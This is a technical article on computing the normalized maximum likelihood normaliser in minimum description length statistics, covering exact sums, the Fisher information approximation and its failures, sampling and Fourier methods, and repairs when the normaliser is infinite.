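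Suppose a rival code uses a weighted average of the coins' probabilities, with weights that reflect some expectation about the bias. No weighted average can give a data set more probability than the best-fitting coin does, so the rival is never more than $\log_2 C$ bits shorter than the NML code, on any data. This limit is 2.22 bits for ten tosses and 3.72 for a hundred. A mistaken expectation can lengthen the code by far more. If all hundred tosses come up heads, the code based on the fair coin uses 100 bits and the NML code uses 3.72.

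It is also unclear which average should replace the worst case. *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (1999) attributes part of the difference between MDL and minimum message length to this issue. It notes that the minimum message length school treats a density over the parameters as a Bayesian prior, and that a code designer must decide whether to minimise the expected or the worst-case length. An expected length requires a distribution for the data, and a user who doubts every candidate distribution has no reliable way to supply one. Grünwald and Roos therefore call the worst-case approach more robust.

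Other criteria lie between average and worst-case regret. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (2022) measures regret by the largest Rényi divergence. This divergence describes how much two distributions differ and has an adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter gives data sets with large regrets more influence, so the criterion moves from the average towards the worst case.

The reply is much weaker when $C$ is large. The class that contains a perfect distribution for each of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses has a complexity of 10 bits. The code length includes all 10 bits even if the user considers nearly all of the class's members absurd, and a code that favoured the few plausible members could be much shorter. Even a small complexity can decide a close comparison, as the 2.22 bits did for the sequence with seven heads. When $C$ is infinite, no distribution can have the same excess on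 every data set.

*Luckiness and Regret in Minimum Description Length Inference* (2011) recommends codes that perform well in the worst case and even better when the data turn out to be simple, without assuming that they will. Plain NML has the same regret on all data, so its regret is no lower when the data are simple. Weighting the parameters with a luckiness function makes the regret lower on some data sets than on others. The choice of weights is subjective, but Grünwald points out that we can inspect its effect by calculating how many extra bits the code would need for each possible data set.

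## Calculating the normaliser

Finding the maximised likelihood of the observed data takes one fit, but the normaliser $C$ requires the maximised likelihood of every data set that could have occurred. Dowty (2015), in *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity*, gives the example of logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. With 100 observations, $C$ is a sum of about 1.27 × 10³⁰ terms, far too many to add one by one. Users therefore regroup the terms, approximate the total or estimate it by sampling.

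### Coin tosses

The maximised likelihood of a sequence of tosses depends only on its number of heads $h$. The $2^n$ sequences therefore fall into $n+1$ groups, and

$$C = \sum_{h=0}^{n} \binom{n}{h} \left(\frac{h}{n}\right)^{h} \left(\frac{n-h}{n}\right)^{n-h},$$

where $0^0$ counts as 1. For ten tosses the groups contribute as follows:

| Heads | Sequences in the group | Maximised likelihood of each | Contribution |
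|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.03874 | 0.387 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.00671 | 0.302 |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.00222 | 0.267 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.00119 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.00098 | 0.246 |

Every row but the last counts twice, so the contributions add up to the 4.66 given earlier.

Each contribution is also the probability that a coin with bias $h/n$ gives exactly $h$ heads. So $C$ is a sum over all estimates, and each term is the probability of obtaining that estimate when it is the true parameter. This holds for any class of distributions over discrete data, and several of the methods below start from it. Suzuki and colleagues trace the idea to the 1998 survey by Barron, Rissanen and Yu, and to later work in which Rissanen extended it.

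Very long sequences need even fewer terms, because the same sum can take another form:

$$C = 1 + 1 + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right) + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{2}{n}\right) + \cdots$$

For two tosses this is 1 + 1 + 1/2. The terms shrink quickly after the first $\sqrt{n}$, so for a million tosses about 7,000 of them give ten correct digits. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) gives such an algorithm's running time as proportional to $\sqrt{dn} + m$, where $d$ is the number of digits required and $m$ the number of categories, so counting the outcomes in the data takes longer than calculating $C$.

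### More than two categories

A die rolled ten times can produce 60,466,176 sequences but only 3,003 different sets of counts. Summing over counts is easy here, but for a thousand rolls there are about 8.5 trillion sets. In 2007 Petri Kontkanen and Petri Myllymäki published a way round this. If $C(K)$ is the normaliser for $n$ observations in $K$ categories with unrestricted probabilities, then

$$C(K+2) = C(K+1) + \frac{n}{K}\, C(K).$$

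The recurrence starts from $C(1) = 1$, since a single category leaves nothing to fit, and $C(2)$, the sum for the coin. For two observations, $C(2)$ is 2.5, so $C(3)$ is 2.5 + 2 × 1 = 4.5. Summing directly gives the same result, because three of the nine possible sequences repeat one category and have a maximised likelihood of 1, and the other six have 1/4 each. For ten rolls of a die, the recurrence gives 14.66, 37.96, 86.83 and 181.73 for $C(3)$ to $C(6)$, so the complexity is 7.51 bits.

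The proof uses the power series $B(z) = \sum_h h^h z^h / h!$. Grouping sequences by their counts shows that $C(K)$ equals $n!/n^n$ times the coefficient of $z^n$ in $B(z)^K$. The series satisfies $zB' = B^3 - B^2$, and multiplying both sides by $K B^{K-1}$ gives

$$z\,\frac{d}{dz} B^K = K\left(B^{K+2} - B^{K+1}\right).$$

On the left, the coefficient of $z^n$ is $n$ times that of $B^K$. Dividing by $K$ gives the recurrence.

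Some applications, such as clustering, need a variant of the normaliser. A class with $K$ clusters should exclude data sets in which a cluster is empty. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Methods for Clustering and Density Estimation* (Luosto, 2013) includes a joint paper that calculates the NML distribution for this case. With two clusters and ten observations, the restriction removes the two constant sequences and lowers $C$ from 4.66 to 2.66.

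Exact methods also exist for some Bayesian networks, but for few model classes beyond these. For a Markov chain, the maximised likelihood depends on how often each symbol follows each context. Working out how many sequences share a given set of such counts is itself a hard combinatorial problem.

### The Fisher information approximation

Where no exact method is available, the standard substitute is a formula that Rissanen published in 1996:

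$$\log_2 C \approx \frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2 \int \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\; d\theta.$$

Here $k$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ is the number of observations, and the integral covers all parameter values. $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks, on average, when $\theta$ is the true value. *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines its entries as

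$$I_{ij}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\, E_\theta\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 \ln p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}\right],$$

where $E_\theta$ is the average over data sets $x$ of size $n$ from the distribution with parameter $\theta$. With several parameters this is a matrix, and the determinant reduces it to one number.

For the coin, minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood is $h/\theta^2 + t/(1-\theta)^2$. On average there are $n\theta$ heads and $n(1-\theta)$ tails, so the Fisher information is $1/\theta + 1/(1-\theta)$, or $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. The integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is $\pi$, so the formula becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\pi n/2)$. Grünwald's tutorial gives the Fisher information of the coin as $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is the reciprocal of the correct value. Using it gives −1.01 bits for ten tosses, which is impossible because $C$ is never below 1.

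The formula follows from the sum over estimates. In a large sample from the distribution with parameter $\theta$, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately normal with mean $\theta$ and variance $1/(nI(\theta))$, so its density has height of about $\sqrt{nI(\theta)/2\pi}$ at $\theta$. Integrating this height over all $\theta$ gives $C \approx \sqrt{n/2\pi}\int\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$, and with $k$ parameters the first factor becomes $(n/2\pi)^{k/2}$. For ten tosses of a fair coin, the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.252 for exactly five heads, and the true value is 0.246. The approximation fails at zero heads, where the height is infinite but the true contribution to the sum is 1.

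The normal approximation holds for one fixed parameter at a time, but the sum uses a different parameter for each estimate, and a rigorous proof has to deal with this difference. Dowty explains that Rissanen effectively divided the parameter space into small cells and held the parameter constant within each.

*Minimum Description Length codes are critical* (2018) derives the formula another way, from the integral of the likelihood over the parameters. In a large sample the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic around its maximum, so the integral, weighted by $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$, is about $(2\pi/n)^{k/2}$ times the maximised likelihood. This factor is the same for every data set. Summing the integrals over all possible data sets gives $\int\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}\,d\theta$, because each distribution in the class sums to 1. The sum is also approximately $(2\pi/n)^{k/2}\,C$, and solving for $C$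 gives the formula.

Both arguments need a sharp peak that is not cut off by the edge of the parameter space. *Theory as data compression* accordingly requires the estimate to stay far enough from the boundary as $n$ grows, and the integral to be finite. Rissanen's theorem demanded more. According to Suzuki and Yamanishi (2018), in *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis*, it also assumed that the Fisher information has a finite upper bound and a lower bound above zero. The full class of coins violates the upper bound, since $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ grows without limit near 0 and 1. The formula nevertheless approaches the exact value:

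| Tosses | Exact $C$ | Exact complexity | Fisher formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.66 | 2.22 bits | 1.99 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 13.21 | 3.72 bits | 3.65 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | 40.30 | 5.33 bits | 5.31 bits | 0.02 bits |

The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and even at ten tosses it is too small to change the earlier comparisons with the fair coin. But it grows with the number of parameters. For the die, which has five free parameters, the formula is 1.88 bits too low at ten rolls and 0.19 bits too low at a thousand. Grünwald cites a result of Foster and Stine that the approximation is, in general, valid only if $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

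### Estimating the sum by sampling

Random sampling avoids these conditions. We draw a data set $x$ from any distribution $q$ that gives every data set nonzero probability, and calculate $m(x)/q(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the maximised likelihood. The average of this ratio under $q$ is $\sum_x q(x)\,m(x)/q(x)$, which is $C$. The mean over many draws therefore converges to $C$, so the method works for any class whose maximised likelihood is easy to compute.

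The choice of $q$ determines how many draws are needed. Roos's *Monte Carlo Estimation of Minimax Regret with an Application to MDL* begins with uniform sampling, in which every data set is equally likely. This works badly for ten tosses. The sequence of ten heads gives a ratio of 1,024 but turns up on average once in 1,024 draws, and the standard deviation of a single ratio is 45, about ten times $C$.

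Roos got much better results from a $q$ that resembles the NML distribution. For the coin, one picks a bias at random from the density $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$, which favours biases near 0 and 1, and then tosses a coin with that bias $n$ times. For ten tosses, the ratio is then always between 4.06 and 5.68, with a standard deviation of 0.75. One such draw is as accurate as the mean of about 3,700 uniform ones, and it gives the complexity to within 0.3 bits. If $q$ were the NML distribution, every ratio would equal $C$ and one draw would be enough, but calculating $q(x)$ would require knowing $C$.

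The third estimator Roos tried uses a random walk through the data sets, visiting each with its NML probability, which is possible without knowing $C$. It recovers $C$ from the average of $1/m(x)$ along the walk. This average depends heavily on data sets with a very small maximised likelihood, which the walk rarely visits. Successive data sets are also not independent, which slows convergence further. In Roos's experiments, the second method beat both the random walk and uniform sampling.

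The experiments used Markov chains over four symbols. For chains of order 5 and sequences of 15,625 symbols, Roos made 30 estimates of the complexity, each from a single draw, and they ranged from about 5,450 to 5,650 bits. The complexities of neighbouring orders differ by thousands of bits, so even one draw was enough to rank them despite this 200-bit spread. Classes whose complexities are closer together need more draws, and a user can judge how many by repeating the estimate.

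### Continuous data

For continuous measurements, $C$ is an integral with as many dimensions as there are numbers in the data. A hundred two-dimensional observations require a 200-dimensional integral. The sum over estimates suggests a way to reduce this:

$$C = \int g(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $g(\theta)$ is the probability density of the estimate at $\theta$ when the data come from the distribution with parameter $\theta$. The integral now has only $k$ dimensions, but one must first find $g$.

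For a long time researchers did this separately for each class, until Suzuki and Yamanishi introduced a general method based on the Fourier transform. They start from the characteristic function of the estimate, the average of $e^{i\xi(\hat\theta(x)-\theta)}$ over data sets, which is the Fourier transform of the density. Inverting the transform gives $g(\theta)$, and integrating over $\theta$ gives $C$.

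The method is most useful for exponential families, a large group of model classes that includes the normal, exponential and gamma distributions. With a suitable choice of parameter, the estimate in these classes is an average of one quantity per observation. The characteristic function for $n$ independent observations is then a product of $n$ equal factors, each obtained from the normalising constant of a single distribution. This reduces the original integral to one with $2k$ dimensions, and often to an explicit formula.

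Waiting times with an exponential distribution are an example. If the mean can lie anywhere between $a$ and $b$, the result is

$$C = \frac{n^n e^{-n}}{\Gamma(n)}\,\ln\frac{b}{a},$$

where $\Gamma(n)$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n-1$. The limits are needed because the integral over all positive means is infinite. For ten observations and means between 1 and 10, $C$ is 2.88 and the complexity is 1.53 bits. The Fisher formula gives 1.54 bits, an error of only 0.012 bits, compared with 0.23 for ten coin tosses.

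Dowty's main theorem explains why the formula is so accurate here. The error of the Fisher formula shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when the observations are independent and come from an exponential family, and the estimates are restricted to a bounded region with a smooth edge. The theorem also assumes Cramér's condition, which all continuous distributions satisfy but coin tosses do not. Dowty also calculates correction terms in powers of $1/n$ and finds that they improve the approximation in finite samples.

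The Fourier method also clarifies when the Fisher formula holds. Suzuki and Yamanishi let $n$ grow in their expression and recover Rissanen's result without assuming his bounds on the Fisher information. They need other assumptions, mainly that certain functions stay below a fixed integrable function for every $n$.

Researchers had meanwhile been using the simpler formula $C = \int g(\theta)\,d\theta$ for continuous data without a proof. For discrete data it only regroups a sum, but Suzuki and colleagues showed that the same step fails for an integral. In one of their examples, the estimate from two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$. The data sets that share an estimate form an ellipse, which is a curve and has no area, so integrating over each ellipse in the usual way gives zero. Adding up the zeros would make $C$ zero.

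Their 2024 proof repairs this with the coarea formula, a result from geometry. It integrates along the length of each ellipse and weights each point by the local gap between that ellipse and the next. The weighted integral equals the density of the estimate, so the formula researchers had been using is correct. The proof requires that the estimate changes at a bounded rate as the data change, and that this rate is nonzero except on a negligible set of data.

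*The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (Lau and Choi, 2026) extends this to estimates with kinks. Its main example is the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The estimate has no derivative at datasets where a small change would switch a coefficient between zero and nonzero. Lau and Choi prove that the set of such datasets has zero volume and does not affect the integral. They also show that the derivatives computed by standard software are good enough for the calculation.

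To evaluate the integral, Lau and Choi use a random walk over data sets that share an estimate. Each step moves in a direction that approximately preserves the estimate, projects the result back onto the set, and accepts or rejects the projected point. The computation per step grows with the cube of the number of observations plus the number of non-zero coefficients, so they present the sampler mainly as a reference for checking faster methods.

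They tested it on simulated regressions with up to 2,000 candidate predictors, of which five mattered. With 100 observations, the penalty strength chosen by their score predicted better than the one chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest. With 250 observations, the two penalties predicted about equally well, and with 1,000, both methods chose the same penalty.

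This result is encouraging for small samples, but it comes from a single simulated design. The lasso estimate maximises a penalised likelihood rather than the likelihood, so the guarantee of smallest worst-case regret is relative to the lasso's own fit, which can be worse than the best fit in the class. The method does not apply to neural networks with far more parameters than the data can determine, because their estimate fails the condition on its rate of change.

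### When the approximation reverses the order

The true complexity always has three properties that the Fisher formula can violate. It is never negative. For sequences of $n$ symbols from an alphabet of size $A$, it is at most $n \log_2 A$ bits, because no maximised likelihood exceeds 1. Enlarging a class never lowers it, because extra members cannot lower the maximised likelihoods.

Roos and Zou, in *Keep it Simple Stupid* (2013), tested it on Markov chains of orders 0 to 10. They estimated $\log_2 C$ by sampling, using very long sequences of 10 million symbols or more, and subtracted the first term of the formula to get the logarithm of the Fisher integral. They then applied the formula to shorter sequences and compared it with direct estimates. These are some of their results, in bits, for 10,000 symbols from an alphabet of four:

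| Order | Parameters | First term | Log of the integral | Fisher formula | Sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 768 | 4,084 | −2,319 | 1,765 | 1,888 |
| 5 | 3,072 | 16,337 | −12,420 | 3,917 | 4,870 |
| 6 | 12,288 | 65,349 | −62,050 | 3,299 | 10,370 |
| 7 | 49,152 | 261,396 | −296,900 | −35,500 | 16,100 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 16,729,322 | −28,490,000 | −11,760,000 | 19,950 |

The formula gives chains of order 6 a lower complexity than chains of order 5, even though every chain of order 5 is also one of order 6. From order 7 upward, the complexity it gives is negative. At order 10 it is −11.76 million bits, and since 10,000 such symbols never need more than 20,000 bits, order 10 is selected whatever the data are. The sampling estimates correctly level off just below 20,000 bits.

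Roos and Zou then generated sequences of 10 to 1,000,000 symbols from chains of known order and counted how often each criterion found that order. The Fisher formula worked only with two symbols and at least 10,000 observations. It scored 100 per cent on some data from chains of order 10, but only because it chose order 10 every time. BIC, which leaves out the integral, did much better, although with four symbols it worked only for low orders and large samples.

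They advised leaving out the constant terms. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since from order 6 onwards the chains have more parameters than there are observations, which is far outside the range in which Foster and Stine's result justifies the approximation. The formula does well for small classes. With two symbols, order 2 and 10,000 observations, it gives 24.78 bits, compared with a sampling estimate of 24.82. This agrees with Grünwald's earlier remark that experiments suggest the formula is reasonably accurate for Markov models even in small samples, but the remark does not extend to high orders.

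The results also do not count against the exact score. Roos and Zou needed sampling estimates of $C$ to find the Fisher integral, so anyone able to repeat their procedure could use those estimates directly. Their selection experiment did not test this option, but it included a sequential variant of NML, which is easier to compute.

The failure is not confined to very large classes. Roos and Zou cite a case from psychology in which the formula gives a simpler model the higher complexity in samples of up to 2,095 observations. Heck, Moshagen and Erdfelder (2014), in *Model selection by minimum description length*, address the problem by setting lower bounds on the sample size for using the formula. For two nested classes such a bound follows from the formula itself. If the smaller class has $k_1$ parameters and the logarithm of its Fisher integral is $c_1$ bits, and the larger has $k_2$ and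 $c_2$, the formula puts them in the right order only when

$$n > 2\pi \cdot 2^{\,2(c_1 - c_2)/(k_2 - k_1)}.$$

With Roos and Zou's values for four symbols, this requires about 11,000 observations for orders 5 and 6, and about 2.8 million for orders 9 and 10.

A sample size above the bound guarantees only that the formula ranks the two complexities correctly. At 100,000 observations it ranks orders 5 and 6 correctly, but it understates the complexity of order 5 by about 300 bits and that of order 6 by about 2,280 bits. The difference favours order 6 by nearly 2,000 bits.

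## What to do when the normaliser is infinite

Every method of calculating $C$ assumes that $C$ is finite. As Grünwald and Roos point out, $C$ is infinite for almost every parametric class whose data have no upper or lower limit. When $C$ is infinite, no code has bounded regret, so the user has to choose which part of the worst-case guarantee to give up.

### Waiting times and an unknown mean

For the number of tosses until a coin's first head, $C$ is infinite, but the sum that defines it grows slowly. The maximised likelihoods add up to 3.53 for waits of up to 1,000 tosses, and to 6.08 for waits of up to a million. Each further tenfold increase in the longest wait included adds about 0.85.

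When the data are independent draws from one distribution over an infinite list of values, a larger sample does not make an infinite $C$ finite. Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008) proved in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* that $C$ is then either finite for every sample size or infinite for every sample size. To test a class, one can take the highest probability that any member gives each value and add these up. $C$ is finite exactly when this sum is finite.

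Even when $C$ is infinite, a code can sometimes have a bounded average excess length over the code of the member that generates the data. In one example, member $k$ of the class produces the value $k$ with probability $1/\log_2 k$ and otherwise produces 0. The maximised likelihoods sum to infinity, but for each sample size some code keeps the average excess below a single bound, whichever member generates the data.

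For a continuous example, take $n$ measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and known standard deviation $\sigma$. The maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean $\bar x$, which is normal with centre $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Its density at $\theta$ is therefore $\sqrt{n/2\pi\sigma^2}$ for every $\theta$. As before, $C$ is the integral of this density over $\theta$, and the integral of a constant over the whole line is infinite. If we confine the sample mean to the range from $-a$ to $a$, we get

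$$C = \int_{-a}^{a} \sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\sigma^2}}\; d\theta = 2a\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\sigma^2}}.$$

With $a = 10$, $n = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$, $C$ is about 79.8 and the complexity is 6.3 bits. Each doubling of $a$ adds one bit.

The choice of $a$ can change which model is selected. Suppose the alternative is a single normal distribution with mean zero and the same $\sigma$. Fitting the mean saves $n\bar x^2/(2\sigma^2 \ln 2)$ bits, and we select the class with a free mean if this saving exceeds its complexity. The sample mean must then differ from zero by more than 0.296 if $a = 10$, and by more than 0.424 if $a = 1{,}000$. With a sample mean of 0.35, we would therefore select the free mean if $a$ is 10 but the zero mean if $a$ is 1,000.

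If $\sigma$ is also unknown, it needs a positive lower limit. Otherwise the maximised density grows without bound as the measurements move closer together, and $C$ is infinite even when $\bar x$ is confined.

### Restricting the parameters or the data

The limit $a$ can apply to the parameter instead of the data. Every data set then has a codeword, and the code uses the distribution with mean $a$ for data whose sample mean is above $a$. Data with sample means beyond the two limits add exactly 1 to $C$, because a normal distribution centred on either limit puts half its probability beyond that limit. In the example, $C$ becomes 80.8 instead of 79.8, a difference of 0.02 bits in code length. For waiting times, Luosto showed that the two restrictions give code lengths within one bit of each other on the permitted data.

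Restricting the data and restricting the parameter have very different effects on data outside the range. If the sample mean is 12, restricting the data leaves no codeword. Restricting the parameter gives a codeword, but its regret relative to the best unrestricted mean is 295 bits. Restricting the parameter leads to less regret for waiting times. If the class contains only coins with an average wait of at most 1,000 tosses, the regret is 1.96 bits for any wait up to 1,000 tosses and 11.6 bits for a wait of 10,000.

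A restriction is easiest to defend when it describes the experiment. Luosto considers an experimenter who tosses a coin until it lands heads, but gives up after a fixed number of tosses and records only that no head appeared. Giving up adds one possible outcome, which has probability 1 if the coin never lands heads. With a maximum of 1,000 tosses, $C$ is 4.53, and the experimenter doesn't have to guess the coin's bias.

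Most data come without such a limit, and a cautious user may choose a very wide range. Luosto describes the effect on clustering, where each cluster has its own code with its own complexity. Widening the range adds the same number of bits for every cluster. For any data set, there is a range so wide that the shortest description puts all the points into one cluster, however clearly they separate. Grünwald and Roos consider restricting the range unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries.

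### A second level of coding

The sender can also choose the range after seeing the data and transmit the choice, instead of fixing the range in advance. De Rooij (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Model Selection*, describes such a code for counts. The sender first transmits a whole number $b$ for which the observed average lies between $2^{b-1}$ and $2^b$, then encodes the data with a code for the class restricted to means up to $2^b$.

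The same idea works for the normal mean. Let $b$ be the smallest whole number, from 0 upwards, for which $|\bar x| \le 2^b$, and give it the probability $1/((b+1)(b+2))$. These probabilities add up to 1, and the regret is

$$\log_2\!\left(2\cdot 2^b\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\sigma^2}}\right) + \log_2\bigl((b+1)(b+2)\bigr).$$

For 100 measurements with $\sigma = 1$, the regret is 4.0 bits if the sample mean is near zero, 11.9 bits if it is 10 and 20.0 bits if it is 1,000. Every data set has a codeword, and the regret grows only logarithmically with the sample mean.

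The code is not strictly optimal, because it wastes some codewords. Data with a sample mean of 0.5, for example, have one codeword for $b = 0$ and another for every larger $b$. De Rooij defends the code by a weaker standard, that on any bounded range of parameters its regret should exceed that of the NML code for that range by only a little, even in large samples. The normal example meets this standard. At a sample mean of 10, the excess over the code with $a = 10$ is 5.6 bits for every $n$. The user still has to decide how to divide the parameters into ranges, which Luosto considers probably the hardest part of the method.

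Rissanen's renormalised maximum likelihood avoids the division by treating the limit $a$ as another parameter. For given data, the best-fitting limit is the smallest one that permits them, $a = |\bar x|$. Inserting it into the restricted NML density gives the maximised likelihood divided by $2|\bar x|\sqrt{n/2\pi\sigma^2}$. This needs a normaliser of its own, which is

$$\int \frac{d\bar x}{2|\bar x|}.$$

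This integral is also infinite, both near zero and at large values, so the method needs new limits $r_1 \le |\bar x| \le r_2$. The second normaliser is then $\ln(r_2/r_1)$. These limits matter much less than $a$ did. If $r_1$ is 0.001, raising $r_2$ from a thousand to a million adds 0.58 bits, whereas the same change in $a$ would add 10. One can renormalise again in the hope that the remaining limits no longer affect the choice between classes, but Luosto reports that this does not work well for every problem. De Rooij found that the normalisers for both Poisson and geometric data were still infinite after one renormalisation.

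### Weighting the parameters

A luckiness function $v(\theta)$ makes the regret vary without dividing the parameters into ranges. It multiplies the likelihood before the maximisation:

$$p_v(x) = \frac{\max_\theta\, p_\theta(x)\,v(\theta)}{C_v}, \qquad C_v = \int \max_\theta\, p_\theta(y)\,v(\theta)\; dy.$$

Setting $v = 1$ everywhere gives the ordinary NML distribution. Grünwald and Roos allow any nonnegative $v$ that makes $C_v$ finite, even if $v$ is not a probability density.

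For the normal mean, a convenient choice is $v(\theta) = e^{-\theta^2/2\tau^2}$, which favours means within a distance of about $\tau$ from zero. The maximisation and the integral can both be done by hand, and they give $C_v = \sqrt{1 + n\tau^2/\sigma^2}$. With $\tau = 10$ and the same 100 measurements, the logarithm of $C_v$ is 6.6 bits. This is the regret relative to the unweighted best fit when the sample mean is zero, and the regret rises with the square of the sample mean.

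Luosto takes a more direct route and chooses how the regret should depend on the estimate. For the normal mean with known $\sigma$, this amounts to choosing a probability density $w$ for the sample mean, and the regret is then

$$\log_2\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\sigma^2}} - \log_2 w(\bar x).$$

Since $w$ must integrate to 1, it has to fall towards zero far from the centre, and the regret must rise there. Luosto's own density is constant over a central range chosen by the user and then falls extremely slowly. The table uses a simpler density with long tails, the Cauchy density $w(\bar x) = 10/(\pi(100 + \bar x^2))$, and gives regrets in bits for 100 measurements with $\sigma = 1$:

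| Code | Sample mean 0 | Sample mean 10 | Sample mean 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data restricted to $a = 10$ | 6.3 | 6.3 | no codeword |
| Range sent first | 4.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| Luckiness function with $\tau = 10$ | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7,219 |
| Cauchy density for the sample mean | 7.0 | 8.0 | 20.3 |

Of the last two codes, the one with long tails is less than one bit longer when the data are where the user expects, but about 7,200 bits shorter when that expectation is badly wrong. A user who is unsure of the scale should therefore prefer it.

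Luosto objects that maximising a weighted likelihood departs from the original aim, because the resulting code minimises the worst-case regret relative to the weighted class instead of the original class. This is true by definition, but in practice the regret on the original class matters more, and we can calculate it for either method, as in the table.

### Setting aside the first observations

The data can also supply the weights. We leave the first observation $x_1$ uncoded, or code it in the same way for every class, and use its likelihood $p_\theta(x_1)$ as the luckiness function for the rest. For the normal mean, the code length of the remaining $n-1$ measurements is then

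$$-\log_2 p_{\bar x}(x_2,\ldots,x_n) + \frac{(x_1-\bar x)^2}{2\sigma^2\ln 2} + \frac{1}{2}\log_2 n,$$

where $\bar x$ is still the mean of all $n$ measurements. No limit $a$ appears, and moving all the data a thousand units to the right changes nothing. For 100 measurements the last term is 3.3 bits. If $\sigma$ is unknown too, one observation is not enough, but two different ones are.

However, the result depends on which observation comes first. If $x_1$ lies three standard deviations from the sample mean, the middle term adds 6.5 bits, and if it lies close to the mean, the term is close to zero. De Rooij, who used a closely related Bayesian code, would rather have results depend on an arbitrary property of the data than on an arbitrary decision by the scientist. Setting aside each observation in turn and taking the average or median code length reduces this dependence, but it takes more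 computation and the result is no longer the length of a single code.

### The repairs compared on counts

De Rooij and Grünwald tested several repairs on two classes with one parameter each. The Poisson class describes counts of independent events in a fixed period. The geometric class, in their version, describes the number of tails before the first head. Both classes have an infinite normaliser and allow any positive mean $\mu$. For the same mean, the geometric counts have a larger variance, $\mu(\mu+1)$, compared with $\mu$ for the Poisson.

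They drew samples of up to 30 counts from one class or the other, with a mean of 4, 8 or 16, and recorded how often each criterion chose the wrong class. The baseline was a criterion that was given the true mean. The task is easy. With a mean of 4 and the two classes equally likely, a standard bound puts the baseline's error rate below 13 per cent for ten counts and below 1 per cent for thirty. Most of the other criteria improved with sample size at roughly the same rate, so they differed mainly in which class they favoured.

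The raw likelihood favoured the Poisson class. BIC made the same choices because it penalises both one-parameter classes equally. To measure how inaccurate the scores were, de Rooij and Grünwald converted differences in code length into probabilities, using samples of eight counts with a mean of 8. When the raw likelihood gave the two classes about equal probability, only about 20 per cent of the samples came from a Poisson distribution.

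Restricting the mean to at most $\mu^*$ corrects this by penalising the Poisson class more. In the Fisher information approximation, the integrals are $2\sqrt{\mu^*}$ for the Poisson class and $2\ln(\sqrt{\mu^*}+\sqrt{\mu^*+1})$ for the geometric class. The extra penalty is 0.76 bits for $\mu^* = 10$, 1.74 bits for 100 and 2.93 bits for 1,000. It grows without limit as $\mu^*$ increases, so a user can obtain a correction of any size by choosing $\mu^*$. Results ranged from good to very bad, and only the raw likelihood was more biased towards the Poisson class than a limit of 10. De Rooij concludes that a fixed range makes little sense without prior knowledge.

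The code that sends the range first and the Bayesian code that sets aside the first count both did reasonably well in every test. A predictive code that forecasts each count using the mean of the earlier ones did worst. Of the samples it classified as geometric with 80 per cent confidence, about 60 per cent were Poisson. Even when 90 per cent of the samples were geometric, which suited its bias, it made more errors than the baseline from 25 counts onwards.

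These are small samples from one pair of simple classes, and de Rooij calls the task a "toy problem" on which all the criteria performed well. The evidence is strongest against fixed ranges, because the arithmetic explains why they fail. It is too limited to rank the two successful repairs.

### Data in curved spaces

*Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Data Spaces* (Fukuzawa, Suzuki and Yamanishi, 2026) extends NML to data that consist of points in a curved space. For example, researchers often represent hierarchies as points in hyperbolic space, where the area of a disc grows exponentially with its radius and leaves room for the many branches of a tree.

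Their first problem was that a density depends on the coordinates. Hyperbolic space has several equally good coordinate systems, and switching between them changes the code length, which is minus the logarithm of the density. They therefore measure density per unit of volume in the space itself, which gives the same code length in all coordinates. The normaliser does not change. When several classes describe the same points, the coordinate term is the same for each and cancels in the comparison, so the new definition matters mainly for comparisons between different spaces.

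The normaliser of the hyperbolic counterpart of the normal distribution is still infinite. Fukuzawa and colleagues restrict the data so that the estimated centre lies within a distance $R$ of a chosen origin, and they also limit the spread. The complexity then includes the logarithm of this region's volume. In a flat plane, doubling $R$ from 5 to 10 adds 2 bits. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, it adds 7.2 bits, and each further unit of distance adds about 1.4 bits. Choosing too large an $R$ therefore lengthens the code much more than in flat space.

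Fukuzawa and colleagues suggest setting $R$ to the largest distance from the origin among the observed points. This is practical, but a receiver who has not seen the data does not know $R$, so the result is a complete code length only if the sender also transmits $R$. Renormalisation might reduce the dependence on $R$, but they leave its extension to curved spaces for future work.

### The charge of arbitrariness

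NML's appeal was that it needed no prior, so a Bayesian can fairly object that these choices bring back the assumptions it was meant to avoid. For the same sample mean of 0.35, $a = 10$ and $a = 1{,}000$ led to opposite decisions. Luosto concedes that no approach can be completely free of assumptions when the normaliser is infinite.

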